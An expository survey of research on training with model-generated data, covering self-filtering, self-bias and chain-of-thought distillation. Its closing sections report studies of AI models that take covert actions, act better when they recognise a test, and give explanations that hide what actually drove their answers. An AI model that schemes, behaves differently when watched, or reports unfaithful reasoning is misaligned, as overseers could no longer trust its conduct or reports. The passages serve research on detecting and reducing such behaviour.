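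A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. The developer would choose a kind of task $k$ and build two training sets of equal size with the same teacher: $D$, which includes examples of $k$, and $D_{-k}$, in which other tasks replace them. With $S_k$ as the score on tasks of kind $k$ and $\theta_0$ as the untrained student, the share of the improvement due to generalisation is

$$G_k = \frac{S_k(\theta_{D_{-k}}) - S_k(\theta_0)}{S_k(\theta_D) - S_k(\theta_0)}.$$

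Suppose the student handles 20% of such tasks correctly before training, 60% after training on $D_{-k}$ and 80% after training on $D$. Then $G_k$ is 40/60, or two-thirds, and the remaining third of the improvement depends on having examples of $k$. Repeating the experiment with more kinds of other tasks, but the same number of examples, would show whether breadth itself helps. If it does, $S_k$ should rise as the other tasks become more varied, even without examples of $k$.

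The developer would have to remove examples of $k$ by meaning, because a word filter would leave paraphrases behind. For safety, the test would also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since a student that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test tasks should come from people or records of real failures. If the same teacher wrote both the training data and the test, any kind of request it never proposes would be missing from both, and the student's score would not reveal the gap.

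## Can a model's critique supply what the model lacks?

Developers can only fill the gaps they know about. Having a model criticise its own output is an easy way to look for errors, and both Constitutional AI and self-rewarding training depend on it. But the critic and the writer are the same model, so they have the same knowledge and misconceptions.

In the earlier coin problem, the goal is to make a sum of 6 with the fewest coins worth 1, 3 and 4. Suppose a model has learned that taking the largest coin first always works. It answers 4 + 1 + 1, which is three coins, and finds nothing wrong when it checks this answer. If one of its samples happens to give 3 + 3, which is two coins, the model may reject it for not starting with the 4. The filtered data would then contain the misconception more consistently than the unfiltered data.

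The counter-argument is that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Factoring 8,051 takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that finds the factors in one attempt out of ten could discard the nine failures and train on the success. It might then learn to succeed reliably.

Both things can happen, so the disagreement is really about how often each does.

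### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of the answers that a model $f$ writes, which is its accuracy if right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g(x, y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

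$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x, y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The definition compares filtered answers with unfiltered ones before any training, so it leaves out gains from training itself, such as learning a test's answer format.

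For a single question, suppose a share $a$ of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and a share $e$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{a t}{a t + (1-a) e},$$

which is higher than $a$ whenever $t > e$. The judge can make many mistakes and still help, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Here is an example with two questions and ten sampled answers to each:

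| | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong but accepted | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy after self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 83.3% |
| Question B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Average | | | | | 40% | 47.9% |

The gap is 7.9 points, so self-selection works on average. But on question B, where the model usually makes the same mistake and then approves it, the accepted answers are worse than the original ones.

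Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement before averaging. Question A gains 23.3 of a possible 40 points, or 58%, and question B loses 7.5 points out of a possible gain of 80, or −9%. Averaging the two gives a relative gap of about 24%.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from a pretrained model, then had the same model judge every answer. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 72B was right 74.55% of the time. When it judged answers by writing a brief justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect, the answers it accepted were right about 78.1% of the time, which is 3.55 points higher but still leaves more than a fifth of them wrong.

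### Larger models and different tasks

The table gives the results of the same check for all the Qwen-1.5 models.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

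Song and colleagues conclude that, when the checking method is stable, the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, and they conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of that compute. The table broadly fits this pattern, apart from the 14-billion-parameter model. They also write that almost no method gives three small models a positive gap, but their figures show this clearly only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model.

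The method of checking matters about as much as model size. Song and colleagues ranked answers by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", without a written justification, and kept the top fifth. With this method, the 14-billion-parameter model's accepted answers were 5.6 points less accurate than its unfiltered ones. Combining checks usually helped. Qwen-2 7B's accepted answers were 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points more accurate than its unfiltered ones with three separate checks, and 5.5 points more accurate when an answer had to pass all three.

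The gains from self-selection vary more across tasks than across models. A model may be unable to verify an answer that a short program could check, such as a finished four-by-four sudoku grid. Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of these puzzles, and self-selection added 17.0 points, but most of the smaller models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

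On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model and was often negative. Presumably a model that can't name the winner of an election also can't judge whether a given name is correct.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can often recognise facts they fail to produce. They trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell correct statements from incorrect ones before they could give the answer. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer collapsed, while the ability to recognise it declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. These two models could neither recognise nor produce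 the answer for events with little coverage, could recognise it for events with more coverage, and could also produce it for events with still more.

These findings are consistent because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers in their main tests. A model that recognises "Hoibalbali" but never writes it gains nothing from checking its own samples, since the right answer isn't among them. It could gain if a document or another model supplied the answer.

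Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts partway through training. The models switched to producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones. This would be a serious weakness in a critic, which could name Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania and still approve Alpaca's outdated answer, Dar es Salaam.

### Repeated rounds and the loss of diversity

Song and colleagues repeated self-selection over several rounds. They trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted answers to GSM8K, then had the new models generate and judge again. The gain from selection fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of every size. On the harder MATH benchmark, this took about four rounds. Some of the increase in accuracy after the first round came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the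 required format, rather than from self-improvement.

The models' answers also became less diverse, which affects later training. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The models were right more often on the first attempt, but they left more questions unsolved after many attempts.

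In the two-question example, if the student learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its average accuracy rises from 40% to 47.9%. But with ten independent attempts per question, its chance of at least one correct answer to question B falls from $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, to $1 - 0.875^{10}$, or 74%, and average pass@10 drops from 94.6% to 86.8%. Another round would probably lower accuracy on question B further, and the model can learn to solve that question only from the correct answers that remain.

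### The dispute over self-correction

A few years ago, the debate was mostly about whether a model could correct its own reasoning when asked to look again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which the model gets no outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

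Earlier work reported large gains from this procedure, but it used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without the answer key. CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and the GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions.

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with the answer key | Corrected twice, without the key |
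|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the procedure uses the answer key to stop at a correct answer, it never changes a correct first answer, so accuracy can't fall, and it would rise even if the critique were worthless. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had responded to each wrong answer by picking at random from the options it hadn't yet tried, two more attempts would have fixed half of its mistakes and raised its score from 75.8 to 87.9. The reported score of 89.7 is only 1.8 points higher.

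Without the answer key, the model has to decide which answers to change. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also found that sampling more answers was a better use of compute. With nine answers per question, a majority vote scored 88.2 on GSM8K, against 83.0 for a debate in which copies of the model criticised one another.

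Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied by blaming the prompts, because an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. They used neutral wording and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. Average accuracy across their tests then rose by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Mistral 7B and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. With Huang and colleagues' wording, it fell for all of these models except Mistral.

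This shows that much of the damage came from the prompt, but the gains are very small, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars. Part of the gain may also have little to do with critique. When GPT-3.5 first answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning, self-correction raised its score from 75.35 to 75.92. It scored the same 75.92 on its first answer when the prompt asked it to reason from the start.

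Larger gains on Qwen 2.5 models are hard to interpret. The 14-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 73.7 to 85.4, but its first answers scored lower than those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which averaged 80.6. The larger model's first answers may have had a problem unrelated to reasoning, perhaps in their format, that its second answers didn't have.

All this concerns revision, which requires the model to find a mistake and write something better. A filter only has to prefer correct answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that two rounds of revision cut the accuracy of Llama-2 70B's chat version from 62.0% to 36.5%, whereas Song and colleagues found that selecting among the base version's answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points. The self-correction results are therefore stronger evidence against letting a model rewrite its data unaided than against letting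 it filter them.

### Self-bias

A filter can still fail if the model overrates its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this with two statistics. Let $x_i$ be the score that a model gives its $i$-th output minus the output's true score. The bias is the average error,

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i,$$

and the distance skewness measures how lopsided the errors are around zero. Take all $n^2$ ordered pairs of errors, including each error paired with itself. Let $A$ be the total of the distances between the two errors in each pair, and $B$ the total of the absolute values of their sums. Then

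$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{A}{B}.$$

Errors of −3 and 3 have a bias of 0 and a skewness of 1 − 12/12 = 0. Errors of 2 and 4 have a bias of 3 and a skewness of 1 − 4/24 ≈ 0.83. Skewness is useful because many small overestimates and a few large underestimates can average zero, in which case the bias would not show that the model usually overrates itself.

Xu and colleagues had several models translate sentences into English and revise each translation ten times, accepting a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. One graduate student graded 50 translations from Yoruba before and after revision, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and its skewness from 0.45 to 0.69. Gemini's bias rose from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve.

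In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. After two revisions that changed little except the phrasing, GPT-4 raised the score it gave its own translation from −11 to a perfect 0. The human grader gave −11 both times.

A pipeline that generates many answers and keeps the best has the same problem. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.8 when it scored a single translation and 20.9 when it chose the best of 32. The increase is partly due to regressional Goodhart's law, which would affect even a judge that didn't prefer its own writing.

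Another experiment comes closer to isolating such a preference. Xu and colleagues had each model paraphrase translations produced by a different system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models rated them as better. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations too low before paraphrasing them and more generously afterwards. These models are now old, and Yoruba, which was used in the experiment, was difficult for them. In a comparison of three sizes of LLaMA2, the largest model's bias levelled off after five rounds, while the smaller models' bias kept growing.

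### Where self-filtering helps

More recent evidence is more favorable to self-critique. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (May 2026), Lee and Liang trained Qwen3 models, already extensively trained in reasoning, on the models' own solutions to mathematics, science and programming questions. The pipeline did not use reference answers, a stronger teacher or code execution.

The model wrote up to eight solutions per question and checked each one in three ways. It tried to infer the question from the solution and compared the result with the real question, then looked for factual and logical errors, and then judged whether the solution was correct. In the strictest setting, it repeated each check five times, and a single rejection was enough to discard the solution.

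Requiring 15 unanimous verdicts is a severe test. If the verdicts are independent and the model accepts a correct solution 97% of the time, that solution has a $0.97^{15}$, or 63%, chance of passing all 15. A wrong solution that passes each verdict 80% of the time has only a 3.5% chance. But repetition filters out only the judge's random errors, not its systematic ones. If the model shares the misconception behind a wrong solution, it may accept that solution every time, and then 15 verdicts are no better than one.

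The table gives the average gain in percentage points over two tests in each subject.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The abstract reports gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B, but those are sums over the two tests.

Qwen3-4B got worse on both programming tests when it trained on unfiltered solutions and improved when it trained on filtered ones. In mathematics, asking only whether a solution was correct raised scores by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three checks with the same number of repetitions. Strict checking worked only when the model wrote enough solutions per question, because otherwise it left too little data to train on.

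Lee and Liang also applied the same checks at test time, without any training. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem and submitted one that passed. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores on two mathematics tests by 8.7 and 6.0 points. Training on self-filtered data raised them by 10.0 and 6.7 points, a difference of well under one problem on a 30-problem test. So the student seems to have gained about as much from training as it could already gain by using its own judgement to select among its samples, as one would expect if the generation-verification gap limits self-training. The trained model needs only one call per problem instead of up to 168, but preparing the training data takes nearly nine million calls, at 168 for each of the 53,125 mathematics questions.

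The method uses some outside help. Its questions come from OpenThoughts, a collection that other researchers assembled, and Lee and Liang used validation tests with known answers to choose which version of each student to keep. They report only one round, so their results don't conflict with the finding that the gap closes quickly.

### Critiques from a stronger model

Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's answers. The gap grew when a larger judge assessed the same writer, and shrank when the same judge assessed a larger writer, presumably because better models make subtler mistakes. The obvious remedy for a model's blind spots is therefore a stronger critic, if one exists.

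Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, compared self-critique with critique from a stronger model. Their student was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of thought from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained the student on critiques of its own solutions, written either by itself or by DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also trained it on plain solutions from each model. The table gives results on AIME 2024. For the last column, the student criticised and corrected another model's answers, 23.3% of which were already right.

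| Training text | Accuracy | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts | Accuracy of corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 83.3 | 20.0 |
| Its own solutions | 57.9 | 86.7 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2 | 86.7 | not reported |
| Its own critiques | 60.2 | 86.7 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2 | 90.0 | 40.0 |

The student solved problems equally well with either set of critiques, but DeepSeek-R1's critiques seem to have made it a better critic. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 33.3% and 40.0% is two problems.

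More importantly, Wang and colleagues kept the student's critiques only if an outside answer key confirmed their conclusions. Before training, the student's critiques lowered the score from 23.3% to 20.0%, so unfiltered critiques might well have taught it bad habits. The experiment does support using critiques as training text once an answer key has removed the errors. The student averaged 61.7 across four tests when trained on its own critiques, and 59.1 when trained on an equal number of its own solutions filtered with the same key.

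A stronger critic doesn't guarantee better data either. When Wang and colleagues trained the same student on the GPT-4o critiques from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, its AIME score fell from 55.6 to 44.8. They attribute the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, which doesn't suit a model that works through problems at length.

### What an outside check adds and what it removes

Answer keys, programs that run generated code and source documents all add information that the model may lack. A stronger critic model adds its own knowledge and errors. Without outside information or a stronger critic, a model's own critique can still help if the task is easier to verify than to solve and the model has learned to verify it, because selecting among its own answers then makes better use of abilities it already has. Self-selection produced no improvement in recalling obscure facts, a task that meets none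 of these conditions.

An outside check can also prevent the loss of diversity if it is accurate enough. Song and colleagues repeated their rounds of training with Qwen-1.5 7B but filtered the data using the answer key, and pass@$k$ no longer fell for large $k$. When they filtered with Qwen-1.5 72B instead, pass@$k$ fell as before, because the larger model accepted the same wrong answers to some questions each time and the student converged on them. A critic ten times the student's size therefore at best delayed or reduced some errors that a correct key removed.

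Like any filter, though, an answer key can't supply solutions that the model didn't produce, and it leaves the most data for questions that the model already solves. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each question, and the developer trains it on every correct solution. A question that it solves 80% of the time contributes 6.4 solutions on average, 40 times as many as one that it solves 2% of the time. The harder question has an 85% chance of contributing none. The developer can limit the number of solutions per question, but most of the hard questions will still have none.

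*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that overly strict checks on generated code can discard useful variety along with the errors. A program may fail one test out of ten because of an unusual edge case, or because the test is wrong, and still contain an approach that is new to the student model. Whether the program is worth keeping depends on what the student model has already learned, which neither the test suite nor the critic measures.

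## When does training on chain of thought help?

A developer who has good questions still has to decide how much reasoning the answers should contain. A teacher model can correctly solve a mathematics problem in one line, a short explanation or several pages of false starts and corrections. In training on chain of thought, the student learns to write out the reasoning, whereas in CoT-Self-Instruct the teacher's reasoning only helped to plan the question.

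### Smaller steps and more of them

The training loss adds up over the tokens of the answer, so a worked solution gives the student far more to learn from than the result alone. Each step can also be easier to learn than the whole problem. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7 × 26, which a chain of thought can break into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A student that knows one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can follow these steps even if it has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one.

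The drawback is that later steps inherit earlier mistakes. If the student thinks that 7 × 2 is 16, it will end up adding 160 and 42 and answer 202, although its addition is perfect. Let $f$ be the student's answers, $g$ the correct ones and $\ell$ the size of an error. Let $q_f$ be the last sub-question that the student reaches through its own answers, and $q_g$ the one that correct answers would have led to. The expected error is then at most

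$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_f), f(q_g)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_g), g(q_g)\big).$$

In the example, the first term is 20 and the second is 0. Reasoning in steps helps because the second term is small when the sub-questions resemble the training data. The drawback is the first term, which Zhang and colleagues prove can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how strongly each step amplifies earlier errors. In a simplified version, each step multiplies the error from the previous step by $a$ and adds 0.01. After 20 steps, the error is about 0.02 if $a$ is 0.5, 0.2 if $a$ is 1, and 66 if $a$ is 1.5.

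Although this theory is about answering questions rather than training, it suggests why a weak student might do worse after learning to reason at length. It makes more mistakes per step than a stronger model, and longer reasoning adds more steps. The student may also copy only the style of the reasoning, writing "wait" and "alternatively" without checking anything.

### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The training questions came from the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which explores several approaches and goes back when one fails, generated the long reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated the short reasoning. They separately compared Qwen2.5 teachers with 72 and 3 billion parameters. They kept only problems that both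 teachers in a comparison had solved. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
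| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and every larger student did better with long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They describe the effect of teacher size in the same way, but with weaker evidence. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, one of them by only 0.8 points. One more correct answer on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, raises a student's average by about 0.7 points.

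A model's size may partly be a proxy for its knowledge of the subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size. Small base models had larger gaps than their instruction-tuned versions. The tokens whose probabilities changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part long reasoning with four parts short reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 across five tests after training on the mixture, compared with 43.4 for short reasoning alone and 40.3 for long. Mixing answers from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8. The student's solutions averaged 1,249 tokens after mixed training, 576 after short and 3,385 after long. In one example, the student trained on long reasoning repeated itself without stopping, while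 the one trained on the mixture tried another approach and got the right answer. The researchers chose the one-to-four ratio because it gave the best average on the same five tests, so the reported scores probably overstate the method's benefit slightly.

### Comparing students with their untrained versions

These comparisons leave out how well the students did before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added that baseline in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, using the published data and training settings. In most cases, training had made the student worse. For those students, the learnability gap is the difference between two drops in performance, and the developer would have had a better model without the training.

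Recent instruction-tuned models may have already learned most of what such data can teach. Student models whose parameters received fewer updates lost less performance, and an earlier remedy for the gap seemed to work largely because its training settings led to fewer updates. Any claimed gain from mixing data needs to be checked for this effect.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where students had more to gain. They chose 15 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They also let each teacher contribute every example it had solved, since a real developer would not discard the ones that only the stronger teacher got right. Training now helped in most cases. When the teachers differed in size, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped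 consistently. When the teachers differed in reasoning length, these students did better with the short-reasoning teacher on only 2 of 10 such tasks.

The gap therefore remained, but the preference for short reasoning mostly disappeared. The individual results are noisy, with about 100 test questions per task and usually one training run. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. On two tasks where the stronger teacher had provided 1.3 to 1.8 times as much data, its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers restricted both teachers to the same examples.

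Training on short reasoning can also make a student worse. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions to create a series of intermediate teachers. They used three such series to train three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The students scored lower than before this training at 41 of 54 measured points, including six of the nine with the teachers that answered most briefly.

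The amount of data also matters. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that Gemma3-1B-it fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 long examples, and its answers became much longer. With more examples, all the tested models recovered and gave shorter answers, and the larger models recovered faster and more fully. The experiments on the learnability gap used at most 7,500 examples, so they may have tested the smaller students when their accuracy was near its lowest.

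The case for training on long reasoning is much stronger for large students. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. Seven of eight students with 7 to 32 billion parameters improved noticeably. Training on 4,618 long solutions from QwQ raised the 32B student's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 66.3. Training on short solutions from a public dataset lowered it to 43.8, but those solutions came from different authors, so length isn't the only difference.

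### When correct reasoning is hard to learn from

Large datasets often combine solutions from several sources. MathInstruct, for example, draws on 13 collections, some with explanations in words and others with short programs. Even if each solution is correct and easy to follow, the combination may be hard to learn from.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theoretical result that some functions take too much computation to learn from questions and final answers alone. These functions become easy to learn when the data include the intermediate steps, because the learner then only has to predict one token at a time. That result assumes all the steps come from a single source.

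Suppose instead that one source solves some of the questions with algebra and another solves the rest with programs. The learner can train a separate predictor on each source and use both to answer a new question. One of the two solutions will probably be right, but the learner may have no way to identify which. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always do appreciably better than guessing in this situation, even if every training example is labelled with its source.

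A second proof covers solutions that come from several sources at random, with no labels showing which source produced each one. A modest number of solutions from any one source would be enough to learn from, but a much larger unlabeled mixture may not be.

Training on chain of thought is more promising when the learner can choose which source provides the solutions. In each round, Joshi and colleagues' algorithm requests solutions to a small batch of questions from one source and trains a new predictor. It then combines the predictors by boosting, a method that concentrates on examples the earlier predictors got wrong. Higher accuracy requires a few more rounds but no more solutions per round.

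These proofs concern worst cases for a very simple kind of model, so they don't contradict the finding that a mixture of long and short reasoning helped Qwen2.5-3B. They do show that a dataset can be unlearnable for the student even if every solution in it passes a filter. The problem lies in how the solutions fit together, which checking them one at a time won't reveal.

### Training on damaged reasoning

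Damaging the reasoning before training is another way to find out what students learn from it. Li, Cao and colleagues altered the 4,618 QwQ solutions in several ways. When they rearranged or removed steps, they left the write-up after the reasoning intact. The table gives the 32B student's average score on the four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
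| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The damage from shuffling supports the first claim, but the result for replacing every digit shows that the second is too strong.

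The difference between 70% and 100% may come from how often the correct digit still appears. A random replacement is the right digit one time in ten, so when 70% of digits are replaced, the correct digit appears 37% of the time (30% + 7%) and each wrong digit 7% of the time. The correct digit is still by far the most likely, so the student can learn it. When all digits are replaced, every digit is equally likely and the student has nothing to learn. If this explanation is right, training averages out random errors, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it would also correct a mistake the teacher makes every time.

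The shuffled data show how a proxy can mislead. Each step is sensible and on topic, and students trained on these data wrote long answers full of reflective words. More than 92% of their answers opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. A filter that rewards length or signs of reflection would accept both the data and the student, even though the training had achieved nothing.

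Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a case where nonsensical reasoning did as well as correct reasoning. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The reasoning recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line. For some models, they swapped these records between mazes, pairing each maze and its correct path with a search through a different maze.

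On mazes like those in training, one model found a valid path 10.0% of the time when trained on paths alone, 79.9% with the correct search records and 83.3% with the swapped ones. On a second type of maze, the figures were 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones. Even models trained on correct records sometimes gave a valid path after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning on the second type of maze then raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

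This seems to conflict with the 32B student's poor results after training on steps from other problems. One likely explanation is that a swapped record is coherent from start to finish and always irrelevant, so the model can learn to write it and ignore its content. Inserted steps, however, break up a solution that the student would otherwise have followed. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, which fits this explanation. This pattern also resembles the theoretical result on mixed sources. It is less clear why irrelevant text should help at all, though it does give the model more computation before it answers.

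A judge that checks whether reasoning is sound would have rejected all the swapped records and kept many of the steps in the shuffled solutions. Its verdict is weak evidence of what a student will learn. Developers may still want sound reasoning because people can use it to check what a model is doing.

### Reasoning about rules of behaviour

OpenAI has used chain of thought to teach safety rules as well as mathematics. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A model receives a request with the relevant part of a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the pipeline keeps the best. The student model then trains on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy in the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning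 follows, again with a judge that has the policy.

OpenAI's resulting reasoning models were harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Reasoning about why a rule applies may help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a harder test, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for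 o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

Part of this thirtyfold drop may come from the models recognising that they were being tested. After training, their reasoning mentioned evaluation more often. The researchers also found causal evidence that awareness of a test made covert actions less likely and that unawareness made them more likely. The method clearly changed behaviour in the evaluations, but it is uncertain how much of the change would carry over to ordinary use.

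### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

The researchers could detect this awareness only when a model wrote it down, and models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but they justified the choice with arguments about the subject and didn't mention the pattern.

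Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

A judge in a data pipeline can therefore approve reasoning that had little to do with the answer. Suppose a teacher picks option A because of such a hint and writes a plausible argument for it. If A happens to be correct, the example passes checks of both the answer and the argument, and the student learns to justify answers convincingly after the fact. If the policy in deliberative alignment has a similar effect, a model may learn to cite the right rule without basing its behavior on that rule.

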